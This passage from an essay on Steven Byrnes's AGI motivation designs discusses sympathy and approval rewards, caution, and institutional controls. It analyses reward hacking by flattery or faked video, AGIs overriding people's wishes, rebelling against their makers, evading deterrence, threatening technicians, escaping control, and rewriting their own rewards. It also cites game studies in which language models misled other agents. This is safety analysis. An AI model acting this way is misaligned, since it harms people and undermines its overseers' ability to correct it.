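An AGI that dealt with people as database entries might rarely trigger its detectors. It might also mistake its own feelings for theirs if it lacked the brain's way of briefly shutting out its own state. For example, it could feel pleased about finishing a job, think of the customer, and register the customer as pleased.

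Finally, these thoughts would have to trigger rewards. Watching videos could lead to Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people in them aren't reacting to the AGI. For Approval Reward, the AGI would need to talk with live people, who might give it a problem and say "great!" when it solved the problem. Programmers could choose whom the AGI admired by training a classifier to recognise those people on video.

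Praise would reward answers that only looked right as well as ones that were right. If the AGI's admiration depended on a classifier recognising a face, the AGI might also learn to get its reward from a fake video of that face. Byrnes knows that wanting approval can lead to flattery, but he would still include that desire as one motive among several, partly because it also supports things like respect for democratic fairness. He can't think of another plausible way to get the AGI to use its concepts or to trigger the rewards.

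### How strong sympathy should be

Even if all of this worked, programmers would still have to decide how strong to make sympathy. Too little would leave people unprotected when the AGI wanted something they had. Too much would also be dangerous, because sympathy responds to how people feel, which may differ from what they want. Byrnes's examples are slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink and forcing someone into a machine that supplies pleasant experiences. He thinks Sympathy Reward gives people some motivation to do such things, but that Approval Reward usually outweighs it.

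A worked example shows why the right strength is hard to find. Suppose a widow refuses a pill that would end her grief. The pill would spare her 60 points of displeasure. The AGI takes pride in respecting people's wishes, which counts for 30 points against giving her the pill secretly. If *s* is the strength of its sympathy, it drugs her when

*s* × 60 > 30,

which means when *s* is above 0.5.

The widow's heating has also broken down. She hasn't noticed, so she has expressed no wish about it, and the cold would cost her 60 points. Repairing it would cost the AGI 9 points. It makes the repair when

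*s* × 60 > 9,

which means when *s* is above 0.15. Any strength between 0.15 and 0.5 therefore gives a good result in both cases.

Byrnes's imagined optimist argues that some range of sympathy levels should do some good without overriding every other motive. With almost no sympathy, the AGI would do nothing for people, and with unlimited sympathy it would care only about their pleasure. The pessimist answers that this argument isn't conclusive and doesn't help much if nobody knows which levels are right.

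The widow's case shows how the argument could fail. Suppose the AGI invents a treatment that would make her 600 points better off instead of 60. It would then override her wishes at any strength above 0.05, but it would still repair her heating only at strengths above 0.15, so no setting would give a good result in both cases. A setting that worked well while the AGI was weak could therefore stop working as the AGI became more capable. This might look like corruption by power, even though the AGI would give her feelings as much weight as before.

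As with pride, programmers could limit the reward or make the AGI's aversion grow with the size of the temptation. But they would have to find the right limit or the right growth rate.

Sympathy may also be hard to adjust on its own. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* attributes sympathy and the wish for approval to the same circuit, and the balance between them depends on when the circuit usually fires. If it fires mostly during eye contact, when the other person is thinking about you, you come to care more about being liked. If it also fires readily when you see people from a distance, you become more compassionate. An AGI would keep having such experiences after its release. If it grew powerful and mostly watched people without talking to them, its sympathy might grow relative to its wish for approval, which would make it more tempted to make people happy against their will.

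Strong sympathy can also lead someone to favour one person at another's expense, or to choose relief today over a better life later. Byrnes considers this the main truth in Paul Bloom's 2016 book *Against Empathy*.

### Caution and the sense that someone matters

Human sympathy also has a built-in link to power that a designer might want to remove. People react more strongly to their boss's feelings than to a neighbour's, even if they like both equally. In Byrnes's account, this is because recognising someone causes a burst of physiological arousal, which multiplies both sympathy and the wish for approval. The burst is larger for people who could strongly affect one's life, and probably also for tall people, who might win a fight. If an AGI had this link, its sympathy could weaken as it came to depend on people less.

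Byrnes has described how a friend who will admire you whatever you do can start to seem low-stakes, so her admiration becomes less rewarding and you look for someone harder to impress. A powerful AGI surrounded by grateful or frightened people might similarly tire of their approval and seek approval from other AGIs.

A designer could give everyone the same multiplier. More ambitiously, the designer could base it on how much the AGI could affect the person, instead of how much the person could affect the AGI, so that its concern would grow with its power. But in Byrnes's account, very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself. An AGI that felt responsible for 8 billion people might have a strong incentive to stop thinking about them. No evidence supports either idea yet.

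The weight an AGI gives to penalties looks easier to control. The governor took the farmer's field partly because power had lowered that weight and raised the weight on rewards. If programmers fixed both weights, an AGI would get bolder only as the real risks shrank.

Developers might also be tempted to make an AGI unusually cautious. Responding to *Notes*, one commenter recommended making AGIs so risk-averse that they would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. The commenter drew on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, and cited an example in which risk aversion reduced the payment needed for good work from 2% of the universe to $1.99.

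Byrnes replied with an example in which a cautious AGI wants to stop a dangerous rival. It could rebel against its makers, with a 50% chance of success, or give them honest advice, which they might not take. Failure leads to the same catastrophe either way, and the AGI values a successful rebellion more than successful advice. However cautious it is, it therefore does better by rebelling unless honest advice has more than a 50% chance of working. It might also flatter its makers with bad advice and collect its reward immediately. The commenter thought an honest attempt to reduce the danger would almost always succeed, so the disagreement is largely about that probability.

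Caution also loses its effect when an agent can escape punishment, because a fine that an AGI has no chance of paying won't deter it, however heavily it weighs fines. Raising the weight on every penalty would also make sympathetic pain worse, and so strengthen the temptation to look away from suffering.

### Institutions in place of dependence

Whether an AGI needs people, and whether they can punish it, depends on who controls the power stations, the chip factories and the off switch, not on its reward function. Its makers could keep all of these under human control. They could also require human consent for major decisions, divide authority among several systems and let outsiders inspect them.

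Sanctions can change an agent's behaviour without changing its motives. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in a game where everyone gains if the players contribute to a common fund, but each is tempted to let the others pay. Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16% to 100% when a manager could punish it. But when all the players came from the same model family, the first elected manager stayed in power indefinitely. Copies of one AGI might also be poor at holding each other to account.

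*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) found that when language models held positions of authority, the structure of government generally affected the results more than the choice of model did. However, sufficiently capable models could overwhelm this effect where constraints were weak. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) presents case studies in which models exploited unequal authority or misled other agents. The models in both papers were again playing roles, so the results are weak evidence about an AGI. But if capable models can overwhelm weak institutions even in a game, that is a reason to doubt that such institutions would restrain a far more capable machine.

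Being needed by the powerful protects people less than it might seem to. Slaveholders depended heavily on the people they enslaved, and used violence to keep them working. Dependence gives the powerful more reason to treat people well when those people are free to refuse or leave. An AGI that needed human technicians could threaten them, or make sure they had nowhere else to work.

A more capable AGI would also be harder to deter. Suppose inspectors catch half of a weak AGI's offences but only one in 1,000 of a strong one's. To deter the strong AGI equally well, the penalty would have to be 500 times larger, and the AGI might be able to refuse it. Commercial competition would add to the problem, because an AGI that waits for permission gets less done. Byrnes assumes that many groups could build a powerful AGI soon after the first, so one careful company could not keep restrictions in place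 for everyone.

Other AGIs might be able to punish an AGI when humans no longer could. That would restore some of the rough equality of power under which human morals developed, but the AGIs might protect only each other. In a discussion with Byrnes, one participant worried that AGIs might conclude through reasoning that they should be selfish but cooperate with other strong agents, which would leave humans out.

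Byrnes's favourite plan is to build an AGI that loves working out the truth and sharing it, give it read-only access to books and websites, and leave the decisions to people. It would have much less control over anyone's life than a governor has, though it might still be dangerously persuasive. Byrnes expects even this plan to fail, and prefers it only because the others seem worse. He thinks an AGI that acted on its own to protect the world from dangerous AI would almost certainly escape human control and become a global dictator. He hopes it would be a benevolent one, or would eventually give up its power.

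Institutions would still be useful while they worked, because as long as people could switch the AGI off, they could examine its motives and rewrite its reward function. Later, the AGI might be able to rewrite its own reward function. Byrnes thinks an AGI built to one of his plans would choose to keep the drives he gave it, if the plan worked at all, but he admits he hasn't thought about this very carefully.
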